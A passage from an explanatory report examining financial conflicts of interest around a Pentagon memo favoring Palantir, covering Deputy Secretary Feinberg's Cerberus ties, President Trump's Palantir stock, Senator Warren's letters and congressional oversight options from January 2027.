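Feinberg's finances matter most here because he wrote the memo. On the available evidence, he had no direct financial reason to favor Palantir and no legal duty to step aside. That evidence is incomplete, because a 13F omits private investments and can be several months out of date. Feinberg also moved his Cerberus holdings into an irrevocable trust for his adult children, whose interests the recusal law does not count. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reports that such a transfer is legal but that ethics experts say it undermines the law's purpose. Nothing suggests that the trust owns Palantir stock.

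Feinberg's ethics agreement also requires him to stay out of matters in which he knows Cerberus or a related company is a party. It would not have kept him from writing to his staff about Palantir.

### President Trump's Palantir stock

President Trump's 2025 disclosure lists at least $1 million of Palantir stock, a financial interest in the company's success, but his holdings may have been different by August 2026. NOTUS, a news site in Washington, reports that he sold between $1.1 million and roughly $5.3 million of the stock in February and bought between $260,000 and about $650,000 in the first quarter. His net sales were therefore between $450,000 and $5 million. Because he bought more stock in March, he probably still had some at the end of that month.

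Under the formal arrangement, Trump's brokerage firms cannot accept trade requests from him or his family, according to Truthdig's *Trump Acquired as Much as $24 Million in Defense Stocks Last Year*, which reprints a Responsible Statecraft analysis. But he has no blind trust, which would keep him from knowing what he owns, so he could know that a government decision would help one of his investments.

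The potential gain from this purchase was small for someone with his wealth. The memo's ceiling is about 3% of the $8.15 billion revenue Palantir forecast for 2026. If the purchase had raised Palantir's share price by 3%, $1 million of stock would have gained $30,000. The actual effect was probably smaller, because officials may not spend the full amount and some of it may only continue existing business.

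There is no public evidence that Trump asked for the memo or knew about it. The reports of his trades are an unreliable way to check his holdings at the time, since JURIST found that he filed some late. One report covered 3,555 trades from the first three months of 2026, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to Trump re Stock Trades* (2026).

### Other officials and Peter Thiel

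The Next Web counts at least 100 administration officials with some investment in Palantir, roughly one in 15 of the more than 1,500 appointees in ProPublica's database. The true number may be higher, because agencies did not provide records that ProPublica requested for about 1,200 people. Some officials who reported the stock may have sold it since.

Most of the 100 shareholders probably had nothing to do with munitions, since Palantir is a large company that many people own stock in. A more useful list would include only the under secretary, the comptroller, the staff who drafted the memo, and any BOND executives who advised them. If one of these people owned more than $15,000 of the stock and worked on the memo without a waiver, there could be a serious legal problem, but the count of 100 doesn't show whether anyone did.

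Thiel's ties are mainly political. He co-founded Palantir, gave money to Trump and advised him in his first term, and his circle did much to help Vice President Vance early in his career. These connections may make it easier for Palantir to get a meeting, but they are weak evidence of influence on this purchase, because the company's military business also grew under President Biden, whose administration signed the $480 million Maven contract in 2024. Thiel's fortune does not create a conflict of interest for Feinberg unless Feinberg has a financial connection to it.

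The safeguards for finding violations have also been weakened. On his first day back in office, Trump canceled a Biden order that had required appointees to sign an ethics pledge. He later fired 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies, and removed the head of the Office of Government Ethics. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the office still had no head.

### Senator Warren's letters

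Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Feinberg about BOND on 29 July, six days before the date on his memo. Her letter also went to David Lorch, who runs the Office of Strategic Capital, a Pentagon office that invests in defense companies. She objected that there seemed to be no way to find out who was taking part in BOND and "no protections to prevent them from acting in their own financial interest". She asked both men how the programs would operate and urged them to adopt safeguards.

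The government was offering senior hires at the Office of Strategic Capital up to $438,000 a year, according to a press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren Slams Department of Defense for Turning Over Contracting Office to Wall* (2026). That figure does not apply to BOND executives. Feinberg and Lorch do not appear to have replied publicly. The press release does not mention Palantir, and it can't have been a response to the memo, which did not yet exist in its final form.

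The Next Web's article on the memo mentions a different letter, which Warren sent on 27 July about Golden Dome, the planned missile-defense system, and contracts for companies linked to Cerberus. In *Follow Up Letter from Senator Warren to Stephen Feinberg on Golden Dome* (Warren, 2026), she complained that Feinberg had not answered her first letter, from April. She wanted him to cut his remaining ties to Cerberus and stay out of matters involving the firm for his whole time in office.

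Feinberg still pays Cerberus for accounting, tax and health care services. He had planned to find other providers by April 2026, but the department approved an extension with no end date. A Cerberus spokesperson said the services had nothing to do with its investments, and the Pentagon told ProPublica that Feinberg was fully complying with the law. NetCentrics, one of the four companies Warren had named, told her staff that its owner had sold it in December 2024 and that Cerberus no longer had any interest in it. Warren agreed that this, if true, would settle her concern about NetCentrics.

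In early August, Warren and three other Democrats asked the department's inspector general to investigate awards to companies linked to Trump's sons. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Garcia, Blumenthal, Duckworth Urge DoD Watchdog to Investigate $3.2 Billion in* (2026) puts those awards at $3.2 billion. Palantir's federal contract obligations since 2024 happen to total the same amount, but the two totals cover different companies, so the request is not evidence about Palantir.

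### What Congress can demand from January 2027

Warren could not force Feinberg to reply, because individual members of Congress cannot compel answers. Committees can, and their chairs usually decide when to do so. Democrats take over the House committees in January 2027, and Robert Garcia of California, who signed the request to the inspector general, is expected to lead the Oversight Committee. The law firm Jenner & Block notes that this committee may investigate "any matter at any time". The armed services committees can also examine the purchase.

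A committee could ask the department for the full memo, its drafts and the calculation behind the $243.9 million. It could also request the names of the BOND executives who worked on the memo, their legal status, and any recusals or waivers. It could ask Palantir for price quotes and messages to BOND. If officials ignored a subpoena, the House could hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. A civil lawsuit could take years.

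On 20 November 2026, Trump signed an executive order that made it harder to get records from contractors. Contractors and subcontractors must tell both the White House and the agency about requests from Congress and obey any instructions to withhold information, according to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026). An agency can cancel the contracts of a company that disobeys or bar it from future ones.

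If Garcia asked Palantir for its messages to BOND and the White House told it to withhold them, the company would have to risk either being held in contempt of Congress or losing its federal contracts. The US government provided about 42% of Palantir's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the company would have a strong reason to obey the White House. Even a voluntary answer like the one NetCentrics gave Warren's staff would now require notice to the White House.

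The administration argues that it can't share sensitive information with contractors if they might pass it to Congress. This is a fair concern about a list of which missiles are late and why, but a much weaker reason to hide who attended a BOND meeting. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" and warned that whistleblower law would not protect a contractor that lost its work for answering Congress. A court may strike the order down, but a company deciding how to respond in January could not count on that.

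Congress could also use the unfinished fiscal 2027 defense budget to require the department to publish the names of BOND's participants and its ethics rules before spending the $88 million requested. This would not need Palantir's cooperation, but Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.
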